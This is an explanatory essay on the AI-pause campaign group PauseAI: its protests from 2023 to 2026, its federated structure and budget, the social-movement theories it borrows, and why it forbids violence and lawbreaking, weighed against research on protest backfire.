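# How PauseAI models itself on earlier protest movements and lawful nonviolent activism

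## What is PauseAI, and what protests has it held?

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its members worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and they think companies are racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control. They write to politicians, brief legislators, train volunteers and hold lawful street protests. The first protest drew a handful of people, and the largest, in London in November 2026, drew between several hundred and a thousand. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a legally separate American organisation with the same cause.

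### The demand for a pause

PauseAI calls for an international halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, until people can build such systems safely and under democratic control. PauseAI Global (2026), which coordinates the national chapters, says in its charter that it is not against technology and does not want a permanent stop. PauseAI's texts differ on when the halt would end. Under the charter, the end depends on binding international safety standards, whereas *About Us* requires both democratic control of frontier AI and proof that it is safe. Governments could agree on standards long before anyone could prove a very capable system safe, so the second test might hold back development for much longer.

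In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes call for a treaty that would impose a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable AI systems, with a means of verifying compliance and a standing body to enforce it. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the essay is an appeal for funds as well as an account of the group. The two reject a halt by one country alone because others would carry on. They see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better one if it turned up, but they think a movement needs a single demand that supporters can defend and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies.

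The idea of a pause was about two months older than PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Prominent researchers and businesspeople signed it, but the laboratories went on training. PauseAI (2023) recalled the letter in a press release that autumn, but its own demand went further. It set no length for the halt and wanted governments to impose it, whereas the letter had appealed first to the laboratories.

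### From Brussels to thirteen countries

Meindertsma put his job on hold in the spring of 2023 because, according to PauseAI, he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI. The group says its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that May. Da Rui and Fournes recall that only a handful of people took part in the first protest.

It is unclear whether the Brussels protest came first. A list of protests that PauseAI kept until early 2024 dates it to 23 May, and also lists protests at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that the London protest was Alistair Stewart's idea and that only the two of them attended. They set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies,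 according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. The Brussels protest was probably Meindertsma's own first action, and sympathisers elsewhere had probably taken up the name in the same week. By mid-August the list also included protests at the United Nations building in New York, in Parliament Square in London, in Melbourne and in the Netherlands.

On 21 October 2023, PauseAI held its first international protest, with gatherings in several countries. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement that appears to date from the evening before, lists the protesters' shared demands. They wanted policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and to apply the restrictions before training starts, since a finished system is hard to contain. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), an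 allied campaign's newsletter, confirms that the protests took place and directs readers to the next one, at Bletchley Park.

PauseAI has used the same method several times since. The central group picks a date, usually just before an international summit, and supplies a common demand. Volunteers in each city then organise the local event, with help if they want it. This suits an organisation with few members in any one place, because it can present a dozen small gatherings to the press as one international protest. The method also makes the scale of the protests hard to judge. PauseAI's milestones give the number of countries involved in its coordinated protests, or name some of them, but don't say how many people attended.

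Over the next year and a half, PauseAI timed many of its protests to coincide with international AI summits. On 1 November 2023 protesters stood outside Bletchley Park, the English country house where the British government was holding the first AI Safety Summit. PauseAI urged the delegates to ban the creation of superintelligent AI immediately, and asked companies that felt trapped in a race to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. On 12 February 2024 it protested at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. In May 2024, before the second summit in Seoul, it organised protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. Groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined the protests for the Paris summit in February 2025. In London that week, campaigners called for an "AI Pause Treaty", and Miller told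 Westminster Extra that Britain should lead because its AI safety institute was the largest in the world.

In June 2025 the group turned from summits to a single company, protesting outside Google DeepMind's London office and accusing the firm of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI called this its biggest protest yet, though Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the attendance at just a few dozen. The protest coincided with the first PauseCon, a training event for volunteers from several countries. In August, PauseAI UK followed the protest with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, which some 60 British politicians signed. According to da Rui and Fournes, press coverage of the letter established that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first giving Britain's AI Security Institute access to test it.

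### The London march of February 2026

The next London protest, on 28 February 2026, was several times larger. PauseAI's main partner in organising it was Pull the Plug, a British campaign set up a few months before by Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. On its event page, PauseAI billed the march as the first by a coalition of AI activist groups. The marchers went from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards international regulation. Pull the Plug's main proposal was instead to give citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people, legal power to decide how AI should develop.

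Most accounts put the turnout at about 300. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. PauseAI's press release gives more than 300. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer who marched wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), but 300 is the safer figure because no other account gives a number close to that.

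The day ended with an assembly, where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Their conclusions are disputed. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". That would be significant for PauseAI, because it would mean that people who came to protest about jobs or stolen artwork will adopt the group's demand without much persuasion. Da Rui and Fournes cite no vote or tally as evidence. Earlier that day, Fournes had told the crowd outside DeepMind that everyone there had "arrived at the same conclusion: slow down".

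Other people who were there give the claim mixed support. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of the marchers that "we were asking for a pause", which is some evidence from outside PauseAI. The people Transformer interviewed wanted a wider range of things. Several raised data centres and their water use. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators objected to AI companies copying their work, and a musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI.

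*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) gives a less positive account. Its writer believes that superintelligence would kill everyone and wants the laboratories to stop making their models smarter, but had "mixed feelings" after attending a protest for the first time. To the writer, it felt mostly like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. Accounts of who attended also differ: PauseAI UK thought the two main groups were equally represented, while another marcher guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one.

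Most people at the assembly probably wanted AI development to slow down. An international halt to frontier training is a much stricter demand, and the evidence that attendees came to support it is the organisers' impression.

### The autumn of 2026

Interest in PauseAI jumped in September 2026. Newspapers were reporting that AI agents had hacked companies, and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that protesters then took this warning to Downing Street. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. On 1 November, the eve of a government conference on digital policy, about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). They wanted Germany to open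 negotiations with the rest of the European Union and partners such as Britain on an international AI agreement.

PauseAI called the London rally of Saturday 21 November its largest to date, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Reports agree that protesters marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, but differ on how many took part. Mills gives around 1,000. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, while the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported nearly a thousand, most of them young, in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. None of the three cites a police figure or explains its count, so a thousand is best read as the upper end. Even at that figure, only a small fraction of September's new sign-ups can have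 marched.

Two weeks later, PauseAI's former partner marched without it. Mills reports that Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people along the same route on 5 December, using the name of the February march, "March Against the Machines". Their demands included state control over the growth of data centres, which is not part of the pause that PauseAI proposes.

### A federation on a small budget

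For its first two and a half years, volunteers ran PauseAI through a server on Discord, an online chat platform. A leadership group of around twenty people set the direction, and a different subset of them attended each meeting. In December 2025, Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two years building the French chapter unpaid, became chief executive with a small paid team. Meindertsma moved to the board, which he chairs.

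The new structure is a federation. Under the charter of March 2026, a few people in a city can form a local group, which needs approval before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter is more formal. It must have shown that it can keep a core team together and run sustained campaigns, and it gets more support. According to Da Rui and Fournes, the global organisation keeps control by having every chapter adopt the same mission statement, values, public positions and code of conduct, which chapters may add to but not contradict. It can also revoke a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name. Chapters refer national press requests to the global communications director, but they decide almost everything else themselves.

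Licensing chapters is meant to stop a fast-growing movement from drifting into general hostility to AI or attracting people who favour violence. The arrangement was incomplete when da Rui and Fournes wrote, because the central organisation did not yet own all the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on. A chapter that lost its licence might therefore have kept its audience.

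By then the federation had more than fifteen national groups, and about two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer. The chapters vary greatly; the French one, for example, has over a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. Chapters now coordinate on more than protests. For the AI summit in India in early 2026, twelve of them ran a joint campaign that produced thousands of emails to elected representatives in fourteen countries.

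PauseAI US is not part of this structure. Da Rui and Fournes call it a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach, and it cooperates with the other groups informally. PauseAI still lists Elmore among its national chapter leaders, which helps explain why outsiders confuse the two. Neither source gives a date or a reason for the separation. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of what was apparently the American group's conference, describes meetings with Congressional staff in which volunteers combined technical and policy expertise. The participant considered the meetings a step in the right direction but hard to evaluate. The accompanying protest attracted little outside attention, though it strengthened the volunteers' sense of belonging to a group.

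Excluding the American organisation, PauseAI spent less than $600,000 across all its countries in its first three years, or under $200,000 a year. Da Rui and Fournes estimated that it needed $300,000 a year just to survive, which would pay for the executive team and two conferences. About $1 million would complete the team and start chapters in Asia, where PauseAI had no organised presence, and $3.5 million would buy the group's first paid advertising. They warned that the existing money would run out in October 2026. The German and British chapters were still active in November, when they held rallies in Berlin and London. But chapters now have to raise their own funds, so the rallies don't show whether the global team found the money it needed.

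## What has PauseAI taken from earlier protest movements?

PauseAI has borrowed mainly from people who study social movements or train activists, and only indirectly from the movements themselves. The fullest account of its model is its mid-2026 funding appeal, in which da Rui and Fournes use ideas from anti-nuclear and civil rights organising, among others, to explain how a small campaign could influence governments. PauseAI's leaders have also publicly compared their cause to climate campaigning and the abolition of slavery, but mostly to encourage or warn rather than to explain their methods.

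### A legislator who agrees but does not act

Da Rui and Fournes begin with an imagined member of the European Parliament. A policy expert gives her an excellent briefing on catastrophic risks from AI, which she more or less believes, but she does nothing. Acting would use up political capital, set her against an industry that her government wants to attract, and put her ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. Her constituents never write to her about AI, so she supposes that they don't much care. In a second version, the only difference is that she has had six months of steady signs that many of her voters care and will remember the issue at the next election. After the same briefing, it is now politically feasible for her to act.

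In this model, the expert persuades the legislator, and a march or a pile of letters shows her that she has a constituency, meaning voters who have organised around an issue so visibly that politicians must take them into account. Da Rui and Fournes compare her position to choosing a restaurant for a date. A full but ordinary restaurant is safer than an empty one with a wonderful reputation, because if the meal is bad, the crowd shares the blame. Politicians likewise risk less by voicing a view that many respectable people already hold openly.

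The story has some basis in fact. At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, a real member of the Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, since a politician who didn't want to act might say the same out of politeness. Beneath the essay, a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, raised the harder objection that the American government had recently banned Fable, a model made by Anthropic, without any visible public campaign for a ban. PauseAI conceded that governments sometimes act without public backing. It kept to the narrower claim that a lasting international pause would go against the interests of a powerful industry and governments' wish to lead in AI. A new administration can quickly reverse a ban that its predecessor imposed without public backing.

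### Moyer's four roles

The division of labour in the essay comes from Bill Moyer, an American activist and strategist. His Movement Action Plan, a model of how social movements succeed, divides a movement's life into eight stages. In the chart published by the Ulex Project (2021), normal channels fail, conditions ripen and the movement takes off. Activists then go through a stage of apparent failure before winning over a majority of the public.

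Moyer also described four roles within a movement. Citizens make concern about the problem seem normal and legitimate, and reformers work through institutions. Rebels draw public attention to the problem through nonviolent direct action and civil disobedience, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking. Change agents build grassroots organisations and try to involve the majority. Da Rui and Fournes adopt Moyer's claim that a movement tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others.

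In their version for AI, the citizens include the concerned public, science communicators and experts such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The reformers are policy organisations such as ControlAI, which brief politicians and draft proposals. PauseAI is the change agent, which tries to organise citizens so that the reformers' proposals can pass. It seldom writes policy itself.

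Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to see PauseAI as a rebel because it holds protests. They answer that its protests are "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded" and are meant to show how large and serious its constituency is. They give the rebel role to groups that build on general hostility to AI. This changes Moyer's idea, which distinguishes rebels by their methods. A rebel in his sense could break the law to demand exactly the pause that PauseAI wants. Da Rui and Fournes define the role largely by its message, which makes it easier to dissociate PauseAI from rebels. Moyer, however, thought that movements needed rebels, and *The Four Roles of Social Activism*, a Commons Library handout adapted from his work, lists reducing antagonism between activist groups as one reason to learn the roles.

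Moyer's model draws heavily on the movement against nuclear power. *The Movement Action Plan* (Moyer, 1987) opens with the spring of 1977, when 1,414 Clamshell Alliance activists occupied the site of a nuclear power station at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and spent the next twelve days in jail. By Moyer's account, those two weeks made nuclear energy a worldwide public issue, and hundreds of new local groups started in the following months. He also drew on other movements. The later book *Doing Democracy*, by Moyer, Finley and colleagues, applies the model to five movements, and Moyer wrote the chapters on civil rights and nuclear energy.

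Da Rui and Fournes cite the book but never mention its anti-nuclear background, so PauseAI has borrowed from the anti-nuclear movement without acknowledging it. The borrowing is also selective, because the occupation that Moyer begins with was mass civil disobedience, which PauseAI refuses to use. PauseAI is closer to Moyer on what a movement is for. He thought that movements and powerholders compete above all for the sympathy, opinions and active support of the great majority, who can either preserve the status quo or change it. The story of the legislator rests on the same premise. Da Rui and Fournes present the four roles as a practitioner's heuristic rather than an established law.

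### Showing strength and finding recruits

Da Rui and Fournes draw on Charles Tilly, an American sociologist and historian of protest, to explain how politicians recognise a constituency. They read his *Social Movements, 1768–2004* as saying that political leaders notice a movement through its combination of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Roughly, its supporters must look respectable, want the same thing, be numerous and be willing to make an effort. They use this as a general model and don't tie it to any one campaign. In PauseAI's version, mass emails provide the numbers, a common message provides the unity, and the experienced volunteers who meet politicians provide the worthiness.

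Commitment is harder to show through mass messages. Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives judge these messages by their volume and by the effort behind them, since a constituent who works out whom to write to and what to say will probably remember the issue on election day. Yet Activoice, PauseAI's emailing tool, lets a supporter send a personalised message to a politician in under a minute, which removes most of the effort that might have impressed the recipient. The tool probably raises numbers but shows less commitment, and if so, PauseAI still needs marches and face-to-face meetings to show that its supporters are serious.

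The essay takes its ideas about timing from Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising* (2016). The Englers describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when a triggering event suddenly draws in far more people than a movement's usual supporters and briefly makes politically impossible changes achievable. Da Rui and Fournes cite no historical whirlwind, but they conclude that a movement must already exist when the event happens if it is to make use of it. PauseAI has therefore built a rapid-response system, which by mid-2026 it had used once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. The rush of sign-ups that September looks like a modest whirlwind.

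PauseAI has also named Occupy Wall Street, the American protest of 2011 against economic inequality, as a movement it does not want to resemble. Replying to a reader who feared that opponents would take over a mass campaign, it cited Occupy as an example of people who shared a grievance but had no clear demand. PauseAI thinks that such a crowd can't show decision-makers much commitment and soon loses momentum. A campaign with a precise demand should also be harder for others to take over.

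The essay's plan for growth comes from the civil rights movement. According to da Rui and Fournes, Ella Baker built parts of that movement by training organisers who then trained others, a method they call recursive organising. A chapter leader's job is to teach other members to do the work and help the best of them become leaders, so that growth doesn't depend on how many staff the central organisation can hire. This fits PauseAI's chosen role of change agent, which includes training people and nurturing natural leaders, according to Greenpeace's *4 Roles in Social Change*, a handout drawn from Moyer's book.

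In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people publicise and run their first event, and later brings them into a monthly call with other groups. The national chapter then makes sure the group could survive its leader's departure. PauseAI's training conference in Brussels in early 2026 drew about eighty people from fifteen countries, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. Da Rui and Fournes don't say how many of the organisers PauseAI has trained have gone on to train others, so it's unclear whether Baker's method is working.

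Doug McAdam studied the civil rights movement's Freedom Summer of 1964, when volunteers went to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote, at serious risk of violence. He compared the applicants who went with those who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to have personal ties to other participants and previous experience of organising. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that PauseAI should recruit through its volunteers' friends and colleagues, because a message alone seldom leads people to take a public stand that involves personal sacrifice.

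This finding probably applies better to PauseAI's most dedicated volunteers than to the people who join its marches. Attending a permitted march doesn't carry the danger that going to Mississippi did, and da Rui and Fournes accept that lighter forms of support can spread through ordinary publicity. One volunteer's experience, which he described beneath the essay, partly fits the theory. He was a software developer who found a video from the first PauseCon in January 2026, and that was enough to make him join PauseAI online. By March he had quit his job to volunteer full time, but only after the Brussels conference in February, where he met people who shared his worry for the first time.

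### Nuclear weapons, climate change and the slave trade

PauseAI's other public comparisons are much less detailed. In April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) cited nuclear weapons and climate change as cases in which turning concern into policy required organised public participation. The statement named no campaign, tactic or result, so it places PauseAI in a tradition but does not show what the group has learned from that tradition.

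PauseAI cites earlier treaties as precedents for policy. Its *Theory of Change* argues that countries have used treaties to ban blinding laser weapons and CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, so they can also ban superhuman AI. PauseAI's policy proposal calls for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. PauseAI doesn't credit a protest movement with either treaty, but these precedents may well have influenced when it protests. According to PauseAI, a few countries often initiate such a treaty, often at a summit, and others join later. That would explain why it has held so many of its protests around AI summits.

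Da Rui and Fournes also write that governments reached an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, which seems to count against their argument for a mass movement. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep developing it. If they are right, precedents such as the cloning moratorium offer little guidance on how to win a pause, and their argument has to rest on the theory borrowed from Moyer and Tilly.

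The most direct claim to have learned from an earlier movement comes from Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says that climate campaigning taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He argues that Exxon lied about the effects of fossil fuels, yet some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same dangerous race.

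De Simone also wants to avoid "at all costs" AI becoming a partisan issue, as climate change has in the United States. PauseAI US therefore welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided that they agree with its proposed solutions. PauseAI has a similar rule against partisan politics, but it explains the rule by saying that people tend to bundle their opinions into left and right, and does not mention the climate movement.

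Outsiders have urged AI campaigners to copy the climate movement more fully. Erik Hoel, a writer and scientist, recommended its "panic, lobbying, and outrage" in 2023. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest, told Transformer that the climate movement was strong because its many groups used different tactics towards one overall goal. Both were advising AI safety campaigners in general, and neither claimed that PauseAI already works this way.

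Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK looks to the British campaign against slavery. He told Transformer that abolitionists changed the public's mind "very quickly", which he considers a hopeful lesson, and that slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish. He argues that a campaign can beat entrenched economic interests. He did not name an abolitionist tactic that PauseAI UK has adopted, and the suggestion to copy the abolitionists' mix of parliamentary lobbying and popular support came from Transformer.

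Meindertsma is not known to have named a movement that he used as a model. When the interviewer in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024) asked him how protests would lead to change, he replied that protests had worked in the past by making a topic better known, because journalists cover them and people share them online, but he gave no example. He recalled that the news site Politico wrote about the Brussels protest even though only seven people attended. Journalists largely ignored some of the later protests, and PauseAI began to put more effort into recruiting.

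Meindertsma valued protest mainly for publicity, whereas da Rui and Fournes value it as proof that the movement has a base of supporters. PauseAI probably took up protest as a familiar way to get attention and worked out much of its theory later, after its protests were no longer novel and it had hired experienced organisers.

### Elmore's comparison with slavery

Elmore has drawn more on history. When she argued for public campaigning on AI in 2023, her examples included the American abolition, women's suffrage and temperance movements. She had previously worked on animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with meat companies while others expose them. She believed the outside pressure made the companies more willing to make concessions, and she wanted AI safety to have the same combination of negotiation and outside pressure.

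Elmore's later comparisons are more accusatory. Many people who fear existential risk from AI belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and some of them work for AI companies, hoping to make the technology safer. Elmore once belonged to this circle and now regards such work as complicity. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore (2025) likened herself to "a spurned lover" because she had believed that effective altruists understood about protecting others.

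That December, Elmore (2025), in *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, imagined a conversation on the effective altruists' online forum in 1858. An abolitionist asks a man whether he will oppose his slave-owning uncle. The man complains that the abolitionist is too extreme and asks how he can keep the plantation job he trained for. He ends by saying, "Maybe I would have helped you if you didn't make me feel bad". Elmore compares people who cooperate with AI companies to people who disliked slavery but would not give up their place in it.

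Forum readers downvoted the post, and several objected in the comments. Jesse Gainsburg, who works mainly on animal welfare and is willing to compare factory farming with slavery, found this comparison "unsavory". He wrote that slavery caused actual suffering, while reasonable people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Elmore answered that people who want to work with the system on AI safety generally say the risk is that grave.

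Eric Neyman and Ben West questioned what Elmore meant by an abolitionist. Neyman took the word to cover anyone who opposed slavery, and he thought most effective altruists would have opposed it. West brought up the New York Manumission Society, which promoted gradual emancipation although more than half its members owned slaves. Elmore replied that freeing some slaves was different from abolishing slavery. She compared the society's approach to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, which leave reform to "the whims of the guilty parties".

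Elmore's answer to Gainsburg is somewhat persuasive against people who share Elmore's estimate of the danger, since they can't call the comparison exaggerated merely because the harm is uncertain. But the comparison assumes that safety researchers at AI companies contribute to the danger, as someone who ran a plantation plainly kept slavery going. The researchers believe they make a catastrophe less likely, and Elmore would first have to show that they are wrong.

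Elmore also condemns people by name. In the summary of her June 2026 essay *On callouts*, she says that hesitating to correct the people who build dangerous AI would sell out the whole world for their comfort. Two days later she wrote that everyone she had called out had already made "a conscious deal with the devil". Her targets include people who share her fears. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcast host Liron Shapira lists himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, among those she accused of selling out. Shapira objected to her habit of psychoanalysing those she criticises, but credited her with widening the range of opinions that people take seriously.

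The comparison with slavery came up again in the discussion of da Rui and Fournes' essay. A critic who posts as davekasten complained that Elmore had repeatedly treated him as equivalent to a supporter of slavery after he attended a conference where Anthropic employees were present. He also quoted her as saying that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US. Alvaro Cuba, the organisation's development director, defended her approach. He argued that people who join AI companies otherwise hear almost only praise online, so it is useful to confront them with the belief that advancing AI is morally wrong.

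Another reader looked through Elmore's posts after the complaint and decided she was probably doing more good than harm. The critic said he would not give money to PauseAI US while she was there, or to PauseAI Global while it shared her organisation's name and, in his view, failed to describe how closely the two groups had once worked together.

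## Why does PauseAI forbid lawbreaking as well as violence?

PauseAI forbids violence because it thinks violence is wrong. It seems to forbid lawbreaking for more practical reasons, so that ordinary people feel able to join and politicians feel safe agreeing with its members. Research on protest gives the ban on lawbreaking some support, though there is clearer evidence against disrupting bystanders' lives than against lawbreaking itself. Despite both rules, journalists and critics have linked PauseAI with people accused of threats or violence.

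### Part of a tradition

Many campaigns that people now remember as peaceful broke the law on purpose. Gandhi and his followers made salt in 1930 in defiance of a British monopoly. In 1960 Black students sat at segregated lunch counters in the American South and refused to leave, and in 2018 Extinction Rebellion blocked bridges across the Thames. Some British suffragettes smashed windows or set fire to empty buildings, so only part of their campaign was nonviolent by most definitions. Transformer points out that getting arrested can itself be a campaign tactic because it attracts attention.

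PauseAI has adopted the marches, banners and speeches of earlier protest movements, but not the tactic of getting arrested. One of its British activists, writing in a personal capacity, has said that the group tries to borrow the look of movements such as Extinction Rebellion so that people recognise what it is doing and its pictures are more striking. A PauseAI march may therefore look like an Extinction Rebellion march, but the marchers have promised not to break the law, which is what Extinction Rebellion became famous for doing.

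PauseAI has preferred lawful protest since it began. The invitation to the May 2023 protest outside Google DeepMind promised "a wholly lawful, legal and non-arrestable protest", held on the public pavement and not on private land. The organisers wanted the tone to be informative and even humorous. They hoped for up to 30 people, and they probably meant the promise of no arrests to reassure newcomers.

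### What protesters and volunteers promise

Anyone who joins a PauseAI protest accepts the group's code of conduct for protesters. Participants promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression and not to provoke it in others. They also promise to treat police officers and bystanders with respect, to avoid offensive language, and to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. Each protester takes responsibility for obeying all local, regional and national laws.

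The code's one exception is that protesters must follow police instructions only "as long as they do not conflict with my rights or safety". They must still obey the law. A protester could object to an order to leave a pavement where the march had a right to be, but could not block a company's door on grounds of conscience, which is the justification civil disobedience depends on.

A second code, which applies to all of PauseAI's events and online spaces, bans threats, intimidation and publishing people's private details. Penalties range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and, where appropriate, a referral to the authorities. If PauseAI sees a risk of serious harm or unlawful conduct, it may also pass on information without the consent of the person who reported the problem.

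In its guide for organisers, PauseAI accepts that people have reasons to be angry about AI but asks them not to direct their anger at anyone near the protest, because "we need to be the good guys here". It also advises against swear words on signs, since the media often won't publish them. Organisers can apply for small grants for "more radical projects", and the guide's example is a big prop.

PauseAI US has stricter rules. It said in a public statement in November 2025 that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law. It plans protests in consultation with the authorities and any security staff at the site. Organisers vet signs and sometimes reject them if a word or image, such as blood, could suggest violence even by accident. They do not allow figurative language that someone might take for a threat, and they assign a volunteer to keep the crowd from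 blocking the pavement.

### Why obey the law when extinction is at stake?

PauseAI makes its moral argument most clearly in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. PauseAI called such violence morally wrong as well as contrary to its aims, and said it avoids personal attacks because it considers them unethical, whether or not they would help. This principle is hard to reconcile with Elmore's habit of condemning people by name, although she runs a separate organisation.

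The same essay also gives practical reasons. PauseAI wants citizens, politicians and the AI industry to trust it enough to talk, and it wants newcomers to feel welcome. The organising guide warns that some people "already think we're crazy" and that protesters must not confirm the stereotype. The protesters' code describes violence as the quickest way to undermine the message. In a small group with a frightening message, one violent supporter could determine how the public sees all the others.

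Only some of these reasons apply to peaceful lawbreaking. A sit-in in a company's lobby hurts nobody, so the moral case against firebombs doesn't apply to it. The case against sit-ins has to depend on who would take part and how observers would react. Most people will not risk arrest, especially those with a visa to renew or a job that requires a clean record. A campaign of blockades would show that very few people are deeply committed, but PauseAI also wants its protests to be large and to look respectable to politicians.

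Even if AI could kill everyone, that doesn't make lawbreaking an effective way to stop it. High stakes also make it worse if a tactic backfires, because a discredited movement would lose whatever chance it had of getting a pause. Someone who shares PauseAI's fears might still find its ban on lawbreaking too cautious, since a trespass conviction matters little compared with everyone's death. Some opponents of the movement go further and say that anyone who really believed in the danger would be bombing AI companies. Both arguments assume that breaking the law would help, but evidence is needed to tell whether even peaceful lawbreaking backfires.

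### What confrontation does to public support

PauseAI goes too far when it claims in its organising guide that there is "no evidence" of a backfire effect unless a protest is violent. There is evidence that nonviolent protests can also backfire, and it helps PauseAI's case for restraint. If only violent protests backfired, a peaceful road blockade would not lose the group public support, and one of the main reasons for avoiding peaceful lawbreaking would disappear.

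In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments, three of them preregistered. Participants learned about protests for causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Some were moderate, while others used tactics that people see as harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used the more extreme tactics. In five, this reaction also reduced their support for the cause itself. Participants tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and felt less emotional connection to the protesters, so they identified with them less.

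The experiments measured immediate reactions to a single protest, so they could not show whether a disruptive campaign keeps an issue in the news for months or forces an institution to respond. The researchers accept that it may do both. The experiments also varied how extreme a protest was, which is different from whether it was legal. A permitted march that closes a city centre might anger far more people than a quiet trespass. The experiments therefore give more support to PauseAI US's use of a volunteer on pavement duty than to a general promise to obey the law.

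Other research concerns a movement's radical flank, the more confrontational groups that can help or harm its moderates. Social Change Lab looked at Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. According to Transformer, the public disliked the blockades, and Insulate Britain itself said that it had failed. Social Change Lab still credits the group with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which more moderate organisations gained ground and policy changed. The causal claim is uncertain because energy bills rose sharply soon afterwards, giving ministers another reason to care about insulation.

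A later survey, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024), gives somewhat firmer evidence. It polled 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder environmental group. Unlike the experiments, the survey followed real protests over time, but it had no comparison group beyond the protests' reach.

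The two kinds of research are compatible, because confrontation may make a group unpopular while helping more moderate groups in the same movement. If so, PauseAI is right to stay lawful but might benefit if another group broke the law. This is close to Moyer's view that a movement needs rebels. That benefit would depend on the public telling the groups apart, and Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence in particular can leave a whole movement "tarnished".

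### Trazzi's complaint

Michael Trazzi objects to PauseAI's protests because he thinks they are too easy to ignore. In 2025 he spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Gandhi's fasts inspired him, as did his frustration with a small, brief PauseAI protest he had attended. He told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, and that doing so takes "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". Other activists held hunger strikes that year in the San Francisco Bay Area and India.

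Trazzi objects more to the protests' brevity and politeness than to their lawfulness. Hunger strikes on public pavements and daily pickets are generally legal, so PauseAI could adopt much of his advice without changing its rules on the law, although volunteers with jobs would struggle to turn up every day. Elmore has said that even single protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

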